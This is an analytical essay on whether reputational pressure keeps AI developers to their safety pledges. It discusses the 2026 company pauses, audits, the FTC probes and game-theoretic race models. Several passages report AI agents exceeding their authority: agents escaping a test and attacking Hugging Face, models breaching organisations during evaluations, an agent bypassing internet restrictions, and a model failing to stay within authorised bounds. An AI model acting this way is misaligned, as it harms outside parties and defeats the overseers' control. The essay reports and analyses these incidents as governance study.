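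The majority accepted that Anthropic might have "noble intentions", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), but held that the company's conduct mattered rather than its motives. Because Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude, the judges thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that the company would alter the model to block work the contract allowed. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, argued that the law does not treat a contractor's open enforcement of its restrictions as a supply chain risk, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). Anthropic's firmness might reassure someone worried about surveillance, but it made the company look unreliable to the Pentagon as a supplier.

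Anthropic's refusal is strong evidence that it will accept a large loss to keep some commitments, but the limits it defended were narrow. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all once barred military uses and reversed those policies between 2024 and 2026. When Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, was asked about an American strike in Iran that reportedly killed around 120 children, he said he didn't know how the military had used Claude. He added that the use did not cross the company's red lines, because a human had made the final decision.

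The worry that a less careful competitor will step in applies to military contracts as well as to pauses, but it led Anthropic to give way only on pauses. One likely reason is that a company that loses the Pentagon as a customer can still build the most advanced models, while one that stops training for a year may fall too far behind to recover. We therefore can't assume that a company willing to lose a military contract would also be willing to pause.

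### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their work in the summer and autumn of 2026. Most of these pauses came after their AI systems misbehaved, rather than when a published threshold required them.

| Date | What the company stopped | What came before |
|---|---|---|
| 7 August | OpenAI paused work on GPT-6 Astra that did not meet stricter controls | Signs that the model might reach the "Critical" level in OpenAI's framework |
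| Announced 18 August | OpenAI paused some training of its latest models for two weeks | Its agents' attack on Hugging Face in July |
| Announced 31 August | Anthropic halted outside cyber evaluations and paused riskier training environments for several weeks | Its models' breaches of three organisations during tests |
| By 25 September | OpenAI paused other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models | An agent's escape from internet restrictions |
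| Reported 28 September | OpenAI shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Poor results in internal safety tests |

The first case comes closest to a company keeping a pledge to hold back, because OpenAI's framework requires safeguards at the "Critical" level even during development. *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (Reuters, August 2026) reported that the company could not rule out that Astra would reach that level, and had paused internal work that fell short of its strengthened controls. OpenAI formally placed Astra at that level for cyberattacks on 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (September 2026), and began releasing it two days later with restrictions on its cyber abilities. The framework allowed the release because OpenAI had promised sufficient safeguards, not an indefinite halt. Outsiders must largely rely on the company's own judgement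 that the safeguards were sufficient.

The training pause announced on 18 August came after OpenAI's agents broke out of a test in July and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (Axios, August 2026) reported the two-week pause. OpenAI also kept its largest planned training run of this kind on hold until 28 August.

Anthropic paused some of its activities after a similar discovery. *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Anadolu Agency, July 2026) reported that the company had traced the breaches to badly configured evaluations going back to April. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, August 2026) described the pauses, which did not halt the development of more powerful models. None of the competitor-based promises in Anthropic's new policy required the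 pauses, so the company was using the freedom to pause that it had stated in April.

Reports differ on what caused OpenAI's broader pause in September. Press Trust of India attributed it to an incident on 20 September, when an agent in training got around a filter and consulted an outside chatbot (*OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, September 2026). The Associated Press linked it to earlier incidents in which agents had probed American government websites. In both accounts, OpenAI was responding to something that had already gone wrong. OpenAI set no date for resuming, saying it would do so only when it was confident in additional safeguards.

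Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra may have been the most expensive of these decisions, because OpenAI gave up a planned product while its competitors were releasing theirs. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the model had not reliably stayed within what it was authorised to do (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, September 2026). OpenAI acted before the model had been released or had failed publicly, but after two months of incidents, when another escape could have brought lawsuits and tighter regulation.

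The pauses show that these companies will sometimes stop work while competitors continue. They are weaker evidence that a company would stop because a test result reached a threshold. A company whose agents have just attacked someone else's computers has legal and commercial reasons to stop them, whatever it has promised.

### The promises of September 2026

On 12 September Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposed three steps: outside evaluators working inside AI companies, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. He committed Anthropic to the first step regardless of what others did. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to match it, according to the news agency ANI. Neither company could carry out the other two steps alone.

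Under this promise, an evaluator inside a company could see test results, security arrangements and training decisions that outsiders now learn about only if the company chooses to publish them. That reliance on the company's own disclosures is a weakness throughout the record. Anthropic's policy already provided for outside review of its risk reports, but in February the company said its models did not yet require it. The new arrangement will be worth more if the evaluators can publish their findings without the company's permission.

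On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with Trump at the White House. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board, the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (September 2026). Trump called the accord "morally binding", but no court can enforce it. The 2023 commitments included no way to check whether companies kept them, so the auditors would be an improvement if they have real access.

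Trump had also said he would name someone to oversee the accord. On 4 October he chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to head a new "Super Intelligence Force", according to Gizmodo. As far as public reports showed by 7 October, no evaluator had started work inside Anthropic or OpenAI under the September promises, and none of the six companies had named an auditor under the accord.

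## Whether reputation can hold AI developers to their pledges

Fear for its reputation can restrain an AI developer only if other people notice when it breaks a pledge, agree that it did, and can withhold something the company needs. The company must also expect to still need those people later. Some safety pledges meet these conditions much better than others.

| Pledge | Can outsiders see a breach? | Is the wording precise? | Who has most reason to react? |
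|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a framework by a set date | Yes | Yes | Governments that collected the promise |
| Give a fifth of computing power to alignment research | Only from company records or staff | Partly, as it gives an amount but no yearly schedule | Researchers who joined to do that work |
| Protect model weights | Rarely, unless a theft becomes public | No | Governments and investors |
| Refuse certain military uses | Sometimes, through the customer or staff | Fairly | Staff and the military customer |
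| Pause if safeguards fall behind | Mostly from the company's own tests | No, as it depends on the company's judgement | The public, most of whom buy little from the company |

### Whether outsiders can see a breach

Outsiders may not be able to tell whether a company has broken a pledge even when they know which step it may have skipped. In February 2026 Google updated the "Deep Think" mode of Gemini 3, which then scored 84.6% on a reasoning benchmark where Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. Google's framework promises new risk evaluations when an update materially improves performance. Gallagher reports in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that the Midas Project, an advocacy group that tracks such policies, asked Google about these evaluations. A spokesperson first said that the evaluations of the older model applied, and then that the company had done additional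 ones. Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro a week later, so Gallagher suspects that users had already been using a new model. Google may have tested that model properly and published nothing, and outsiders could not distinguish that from skipping the tests.

To make breaches easier to spot, Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments specify what evidence would show that a company had kept them. They also recommend that companies publish a report, perhaps six months later, on what they did about each commitment.

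Employees see much more than outsiders, but they have to be free to talk. In 2024 the news site Vox uncovered contract clauses that stopped departing OpenAI employees from criticising the company. OpenAI removed the clauses after the report (Correia da Fonseca, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025, *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?*). Bad publicity can evidently change what an AI developer does, at least when the developer loses little by giving way. Removing the clauses also made it easier for outsiders to learn about later breaches.

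### Whether the wording is precise enough

xAI's framework of August 2025 contained an unusually clear rule. The company would not deploy a model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. According to Gallagher, xAI released a coding model a week later that scored 71.9%, and argued that the rule did not cover models designed for coding. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49%. xAI may have made that model more honest, or it may have adjusted the model until it passed, and a score just under the limit fits either explanation.

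OpenAI had a similar dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, which it released in February 2026 as its first model with "High" cyber capability. Critics thought this rating required safeguards against misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. OpenAI replied that its framework was ambiguous and that these safeguards applied only if the model could also work autonomously for long periods, which the company had no robust way to test. Two outside commentators, Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, found the wording clear, but nobody had the authority to settle the question before the release.

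A number in a pledge helps much less if the company also decides when it applies. A strict rule can also make the company's tests less trustworthy. Holden Karnofsky wrote that Anthropic's old policy created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", though he did not think the company had made unreasonable judgements as a result. If a positive test result would force a company to stop for months, its staff have a strong reason to doubt the result. They may then breach the pledge by reading ambiguous data generously, and even they may not recognise this as a breach.

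### Who can withhold something the company needs

**Customers.** AI developers sell to the same customers repeatedly, which should make them careful, according to Klein and Leffler's theory. But a business that buys a coding assistant gets the same assistant whether or not its developer would pause in a crisis. Anthropic's customers did not leave in large numbers after it weakened its pause pledge in February 2026. Gallagher put the company's yearly revenue rate at nearly $20 billion that spring. Reuters, citing one source, reported in *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (August 2026) that the rate had passed $65 billion by the end of July.

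This growth rules out a collapse in demand, but not a loss of trust. If the policy change had put off 3% of buyers, revenue would have reached about $67 billion without it, a difference too small to notice amid such rapid growth. Anthropic also released better models during those months. Three days after the company rewrote the policy, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products because it had refused to drop its limits on military use. Customers who cared about safety pledges therefore learned within days that the company had weakened one and made a sacrifice to keep another.

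Skilled researchers can probably do more than customers to punish a broken pledge, because they are scarce, rival companies want to hire them, and they know more than outsiders about whether their employer keeps its word. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and warned that AI could kill all humans. NDTV reported that he left before his equity vested, so he seems to have given up money to do it. That makes his alarm more believable, but he was warning about the technology, which he might have done even if Anthropic had kept every promise. Employees also signed a letter titled "Pacing the Frontier", and Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* mentions calls from employees and executives for the government to intervene. But those who want the whole industry to slow down may not be accusing their own company of anything.

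Counting resignations can also mislead. Someone who distrusts the company's leaders may stay because they think they can do more good inside. If the most worried people leave, those who remain may object less to the next broken promise.

Investors may punish a company for keeping a pledge. Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht predicted in July 2024 that companies would discard their safety policies once they became inconvenient, because the investors who pay for training runs would not accept commitments that reduce their returns. An investor who fears lawsuits or a ban might prefer more caution, but would probably worry more about an accident than about a broken promise that harmed nobody.

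**Governments.** The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, confirmed on 30 September 2026 that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. It is looking into alleged unfair or deceptive acts, according to ABC News' *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). Engadget reports that the FTC has subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic, and that eight state attorneys general have sued OpenAI under consumer protection law. Axios reported in September that Senator Josh Hawley had opened an inquiry into OpenAI over its agents' attack on Hugging Face.

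The FTC's inquiries came after companies disclosed that their agents had exceeded their instructions and hacked outside websites, according to the Associated Press' *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers* (2026). Officials would have had good reason to investigate even if the companies had never promised anything. The subpoenas also ask for marketing materials, so the commission can compare what a company told the public with what it did. That comes closer to a penalty for broken promises. But the FTC has not said whether it has found any violations, according to Keith's *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks* (2026).

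**Rival developers.** A competitor can refuse to match a pause or to share information about risks. It also gains customers when another company pauses, so it has less reason than nuclear operators had to press its peers to be careful.

To measure a reputational effect, researchers would have to separate the broken pledge from other events around the same time. Figures on how many people applied to Anthropic or accepted its job offers would help, especially in comparison with its rivals, but the three days between the policy change and Trump's order leave very little time to observe the effect of one without the other. An event study needs a share price, so it suits Google and Meta better than privately held companies. Even then, a typical daily move of 1.5% in a company worth $2 trillion is $30 billion, enough to hide a large penalty. A survey experiment, like Michael Tomz's on empty threats,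 would isolate the effect of the broken commitment. Researchers could tell some corporate buyers or machine learning graduates about the weakened pledge and others nothing, then ask both groups where they would buy or work, though people might not act on their answers.

### How a race shortens the horizon

According to the promise-keeping condition, a company keeps its word if the gain from breaking it is no larger than the future profit it would lose. Suppose a developer would gain $15 billion by breaking a pause pledge, and being trusted to keep such pledges earns it $2 billion a year. That $2 billion includes only the profit that depends on this trust, which may be a small part of the company's total profit. If the company values next year's money at 90% of this year's, the future profit it would lose is worth 2 × 0.9 / 0.1, or $18 billion. This is more than the $15 billion gain, so it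 keeps the pledge.

If there is also a 30% chance each year that a rival's breakthrough leaves the company with no business to protect, the weight it puts on next year's profit falls to 0.9 × 0.7, or 0.63, and the value of trust falls to about $3.4 billion. If outsiders would notice a breach only half the time, the company expects to lose about $1.7 billion by breaking the pledge, so it breaks the pledge even though nobody there has become less honest.

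The condition also assumes that a company that keeps its promise keeps its customers. That is reasonable for a baker, but if an AI developer pauses for a year, competitors may take the customers whose trust it wanted to preserve. A firm that expects this will see little point in pausing to protect its reputation.

People who think reputation works can reply that these companies plan for decades of enormous profits, so future trust may be worth far more than $2 billion a year. If it is worth $10 billion a year, the company has about $17 billion to lose, even with a 30% yearly chance of being overtaken. If nine in ten breaches are discovered, the expected loss is about $15.3 billion, just enough to deter the company from breaking its pledge. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how much business depends on keeping safety pledges, which nobody has measured well.

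### What observers should infer from a weakened pledge

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told Time that the company could not make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead". An observer could take this to mean that circumstances led Anthropic to weaken its pause pledge. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta weakened theirs too, and Harold Kelley's theory suggests that people blame an actor less when others in the same position act similarly.

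But Russia could rearm after giving way in 1909, whereas Anthropic will still have competitors next year. So even an observer who thinks no worse of Anthropic's character should expect it to give way again in similar conditions, and should put less trust in any promise it makes to stop even if its competitors don't.

The change also gives observers evidence about the company's interests. Suppose they think there is a 20% chance that a developer would pause alone, a 50% chance that it would pause only if its main rivals did, and a 30% chance that it would not pause at all. They expect these three kinds of company to drop an unconditional pledge with probabilities of 10%, 80% and 90%. If the developer drops its pledge, the chance that it would pause alone falls to 3%, while the chance that it would pause only if its rivals did rises to 58% and the chance that it would never pause rises to 39%.

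Observers in this example learn a lot about whether the company would stop alone, but very little about whether it sincerely wants everyone to stop. They could learn more about that from what it does when a joint limit becomes possible. A company that lobbies for binding rules on all developers, and accepts rules that hurt its own position, behaves as a sincere one would. If it supports a joint pause only while nobody is likely to agree to one, its support is weak evidence of sincerity because it risks little by giving it.

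Character matters more in judging how Anthropic made the original promise. In 2023 it said that its competitors' conduct would not excuse allowing catastrophic risk. Observers who relied on that may fairly conclude that the company promises more than it can deliver, even if they accept that it meant what it wrote. It was open about the change, which suggests it is honest but does not make its next unconditional promise easier to believe.

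### Whether firmness on military use predicts firmness on pausing

The leaders who refused to drop Anthropic's military limits would also decide whether to pause, so their refusal should be some evidence that they would. The strength of that evidence depends on what Goldfien and colleagues call cost similarity. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 50% chance that Anthropic would pause when its safeguards fell short, and would raise this to 80% if sure that the company was as willing to bear the costs of pausing as those of losing military business. If the observer thinks there is only a 20% chance that the company is equally willing, the estimate should rise to 56%.

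The two commitments also differ in who would know about a breach. The Pentagon was asking Anthropic to drop the limits, so it would have known at once if Anthropic had agreed, and employees would probably have found out. A company may be able to avoid a pause just by concluding that its latest tests are inconclusive. Anthropic also made its pause pledge conditional in the same week, and that direct evidence about pausing should outweigh an inference from its conduct on military use.

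### The best case on each side

Reputation could restrain AI developers even if the public never reads a safety framework. Companies compete for a few researchers, many of whom care about safety and can move to a rival. Large businesses that build a model into their operations must trust its developer about privacy, security and future changes, and some may see a broken safety pledge as a sign that the developer may break other promises. Regulators can subpoena documents, so a company with a record of candour may find it easier to persuade them that a failure was an accident.

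The harm from unsafe AI has also moved closer to paying customers. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, another technology company. A bank deciding whether to give AI agents access to its systems has a direct interest in whether their developer can control them, just as passengers do in how an airline maintains its planes. The pauses of 2026 mostly followed such incidents, which is consistent with developers fearing the loss of these customers, though fear of lawsuits could also explain the pauses.

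The worst harms that pause pledges are meant to prevent would fall mainly on people who are not the company's customers, as the harms of pollution do. Customers would suffer from a catastrophe too, but no single customer can prevent it by cancelling a subscription. A business that switches to a more careful but less capable developer gets a worse product and faces nearly the same risk. Each customer therefore has a reason to let others punish a developer that breaks its pledge. After a bad enough catastrophe, the company may also have no business left for customers to withdraw.

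The case that reputation can hold AI developers to their promises is much stronger for promises about privacy, reliability and control of agents than for promises to stop training. The main exception is a developer's reputation with its staff, which could help hold it to a promise to stop, because some employees care about strangers' safety and can hurt the company by leaving.

### Models of an AI race

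*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models a race between two developers who can promise each other to be careful. The prize is much larger than anything they earn along the way. A careful developer moves at speed 1. A careless one moves at a higher speed *s*, but with some probability a disaster wipes out its gains. Developers tend to copy whichever strategy has earned the most.

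If both firms are careless, they reach the prize *s* times as fast but keep it only if there is no disaster. The two would do better if both were careful when the chance of disaster exceeds 1 − 1/*s*, which is 33% when *s* is 1.5. But a careless firm that races a careful one wins the whole prize, so carelessness keeps spreading until the chance of disaster exceeds 1 − 1/(3*s*), or 78%. Between 33% and 78%, firms tend to be careless even though all would gain if everyone were careful.

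The researchers then let each pair agree in advance to be careful, with a penalty that slows down any firm that breaks the agreement. Firms that refuse to promise face no penalty. In the lower part of the range between 33% and 78%, the most successful firms promise to be careful and punish cheats. They keep their promise if the other firm has made it too, and are careless if it hasn't. A conditional pledge can therefore work well if rivals make matching promises and someone enforces them.

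In Han and colleagues' model, some firms that break their promises survive when punishing a cheat slows the punisher as much as the cheat. They suggest damaging a cheat's public reputation as one remedy, but they don't model how that would happen. They also assume that a firm always finds out when its partner cheats. A disaster wipes out only the careless developer's winnings, so the 33% figure leaves out harm to everybody else. If the model counted that harm, society would want developers to be careful at much lower levels of risk.

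Correia da Fonseca and colleagues studied reputation directly, in a model where only media coverage restrains developers. Users can always adopt AI products, never adopt them, follow good media that cost something to consult, or follow bad media that are free but guess at random. In the main version, good media judge correctly whether a developer is safe 90% of the time. A developer earns 0.4 when someone adopts its product, and making the product safe costs it 0.1. Users who follow good media adopt a safe product 90% of the time and an unsafe one 10% of the time, so safety earns the developer an extra 0.8 × 0.4, or 0.32, from each of them. Safety earns nothing extra from other users, so it covers its cost only if at least about 31% of users follow good media.

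This leads to cycles. When most products are safe, users stop paying for good media and adopt everything. Developers then start to cut corners, which makes good media worth paying for again. In a version with very large populations, 38.6% of the 1,172,286 starting mixes of strategies the researchers tried ended with every developer unsafe and every user refusing to adopt. Smaller simulated populations, whose members sometimes try new strategies at random, could escape that state. Scrutiny also failed when it was too inaccurate, or when either scrutiny or safety cost too much. The model includes only harm to the product's users, so it fits a chatbot that gives bad medical advice much better than a lab that breaks a promise to pause.

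Journalists need a reason to investigate too. *Media and responsible AI governance* (Balabanova, Bashir and colleagues, 2025) models commentators whose reputations improve when they are right and suffer when they are wrong. A commentator who doesn't investigate has to guess. Investigating is worthwhile if it costs less than the share of users who listen, times the chance of guessing wrong, times the difference in reputation between being right and being wrong. If everyone listens, half of all guesses are wrong, and a commentator gains 1 for being right and loses 1 for being wrong, this limit is 1. The commentator then investigates when doing so costs 0.5 but not when it costs 5.

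In this model, developers make safe products even without an effective regulator when commentators report accurately on them. If commentators can investigate only the regulators, strong regulation is still necessary. When commentators have little reputation at stake, accurate reporting collapses and unsafe development increases. The researchers also had language models play the four roles, with partly similar results, but this is weak evidence of how real journalists or companies would behave. The game theory is more useful here because it shows that the outcome depends heavily on how hard it is to investigate. Checking a chatbot's answers is easy, but finding out how a company interpreted a confidential test is hard and may be impossible without a source inside.

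In *Trust or Check?*, Bashir, Song and colleagues (2026) treat trust as a decision to check less often. Suppose a developer earns 10 each time someone uses its product, safety costs it 3, and the penalty for an unsafe product is 1. If a user never checks, the developer earns 9 per use by being unsafe and 7 by being safe. A user who checks every time will leave after one bad experience, so over ten rounds the unsafe developer averages only 0.9 per round. But checking takes effort, and users do less of it once they trust a developer. The researchers find that safe, widely used AI emerges when the penalty exceeds the cost of safety and checking is easy enough for users to keep doing it occasionally.

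Recent work suggests that a company's position in the race also matters. Two 2026 papers, *Humans Are More Diverse* and *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, use races in which careless development always earns more in the current round. In the first, a careless company advances 1.5 steps per round and a careful one advances 1, over nine rounds on average. Under the second paper's payoffs, two companies that are always careful expect 59 points each, and two that are always careless expect 68 points each multiplied by their chance of avoiding disaster. Both would therefore do better by being careful once the risk of disaster passes about 13%. *Falling Behind* nevertheless found that falling behind leads to unsafe choices. If real companies behave similarly, a leader's pledge becomes less believable when the company loses its lead.

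*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), which analyses Dario Amodei's proposal to pace the frontier, describes a strategy in which the trailing company always races. The leader races until it is a chosen distance ahead of what safety research can handle, then pauses until safety research or its rival catches up. When the two companies are level, they pause only if they are not already too far beyond the safety threshold. This resembles Anthropic's new promise to delay while it has a significant lead. But if pausing with a lead is in the leader's interest anyway, observers would learn little from the pause about whether the company keeps promises that go against its interest.

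### What audits and laws add

Outside evaluators with the "employee-like access" that Amodei proposed would make breaches easier to detect. Letting them in would also replace a promise that outsiders can hardly check with a promise of access, which is easier to check because a company would have difficulty hiding that it had expelled its evaluators or stopped them from publishing.

Detection alone may not be enough to deter a developer from breaking its pledge. In the earlier example, the developer had $15 billion to gain from a breach and about $3.4 billion of future trust to lose if caught. Even if evaluators caught nine breaches in ten, its expected loss would be only about $3.1 billion. Deterring it would require an additional penalty of about $13 billion if it was caught. If outsiders caught only half of all breaches, the penalty would have to be nearly $27 billion.

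In *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026), Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology also says that outside testers can find problems but can't change a company's behaviour without other measures, such as measurement standards and a duty on the company to fix those problems. Otherwise an evaluation may become a box-ticking exercise. But even an evaluator who can only advise provides employees, journalists and regulators with better evidence, which could give the company a stronger reputational reason to keep its pledges.

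California's Senate Bill 53 penalizes developers for breaking their own published frameworks, but Gallagher notes that the maximum is $1 million per violation. For the developer in the example, that is less than 0.01% of what it gains. The law may matter more because a finding that a company broke its own framework would settle whether a breach had occurred, and customers, courts and other regulators could then act on it.

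Such a law also gives companies a reason to promise less. Gallagher describes Anthropic's separate framework for legal compliance as much thinner than its voluntary policy, with tiers of risk but no binding safeguards for them. Firms in countries with mandatory environmental disclosure similarly dropped more of their emissions targets. An auditor who checks a company against a vague framework will probably find that it complied, and the clean report may make people trust the company more than they should.

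For this reason Gallagher wants someone other than the companies to write the standards. In American accounting, for example, an independent board sets the rules under a federal regulator's supervision. Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, have proposed that governments decide what results they want from AI developers and license competing private bodies to work out how to achieve them. Dean Ball, however, thinks the Californian law's flexibility is arguably a strength, because the technology changes too fast for policymakers to define the best standards. Outside experts could revise standards faster than a legislature, but they would still need the companies' knowledge to write good ones.

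Some developers now support outside standards or compulsory checks. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed an American standards body in July 2026, and Rubio-Licht reports that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing one by September. OpenAI backs the FRONTIER Act, a proposal in the House of Representatives that would require leading developers to accept embedded evaluators. If Congress passed it, a developer that accepted evaluators would no longer have to worry that its rivals were refusing them.
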